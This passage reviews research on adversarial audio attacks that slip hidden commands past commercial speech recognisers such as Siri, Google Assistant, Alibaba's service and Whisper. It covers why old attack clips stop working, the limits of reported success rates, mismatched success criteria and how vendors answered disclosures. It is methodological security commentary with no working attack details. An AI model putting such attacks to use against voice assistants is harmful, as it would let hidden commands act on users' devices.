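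### Results after a service has changed

Chen and colleagues' clips worked on Siri in January 2019 but no longer worked from July 2019. To find out why, they played Siri eight songs with plainly spoken commands mixed in, and only one worked. They concluded that Apple may have changed Siri to ignore speech over music. If so, the update blocked this way of delivering commands but did not necessarily make the recogniser itself more robust.

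Fang and colleagues reran several older attacks for their 2024 comparison, including the one Wu, Ma and colleagues describe in *KENKU* (2023). It worked for eight to ten of the ten commands on each of three services, but for none on Alibaba's. Fang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had updated its service. A difference between the original experiment and the rerun could also explain the failure, and nobody outside Alibaba can load the old model to check. Researchers can repeat the test of OpenAI's service on the same model, because the service ran Whisper large-v2, whose weights are public.

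A published success rate for a closed service is therefore evidence about that service at the time of the test. It is also less precise than it looks, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, even if the commands are a fair sample of those an attacker might want.

Repeated success with new clips is stronger evidence of a lasting weakness. Researchers made Google's products output chosen commands in 2019 and again in 2022, and *EvilHarmony* (2025) includes demonstrations against Google Assistant. The methods differed, so the results can't be compared to tell whether Google's recognisers became easier or harder to attack. A retest would need to run the saved clips, new ones and ordinary speech on the same day to distinguish outdated clips from a more robust model or a change in how the service handles audio.

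Comparing attacks would also require the same success criteria. *EvilHarmony*'s page lists transcripts from Alibaba's service such as "To make it a warmer" and "You open the window". A person would recognise the intended commands, but both transcripts would count as failures under Fang and colleagues' exact-match rule.

The recent studies test new attacks and do not retest earlier ones. They also rely on researchers' experiments, which can show that an attack is possible but not how often anyone uses one outside a laboratory.

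Vendors have responded differently to reports of these attacks. Chen and colleagues were still waiting for replies when they published, and Fang and colleagues say only that they informed the companies by email. Google paid the *EvilHarmony* team $5,000 and classed the report as a high-impact abuse method. Microsoft rated the team's report as low severity and passed it to the product team. The page describing these two responses does not mention whether either company changed its recogniser.
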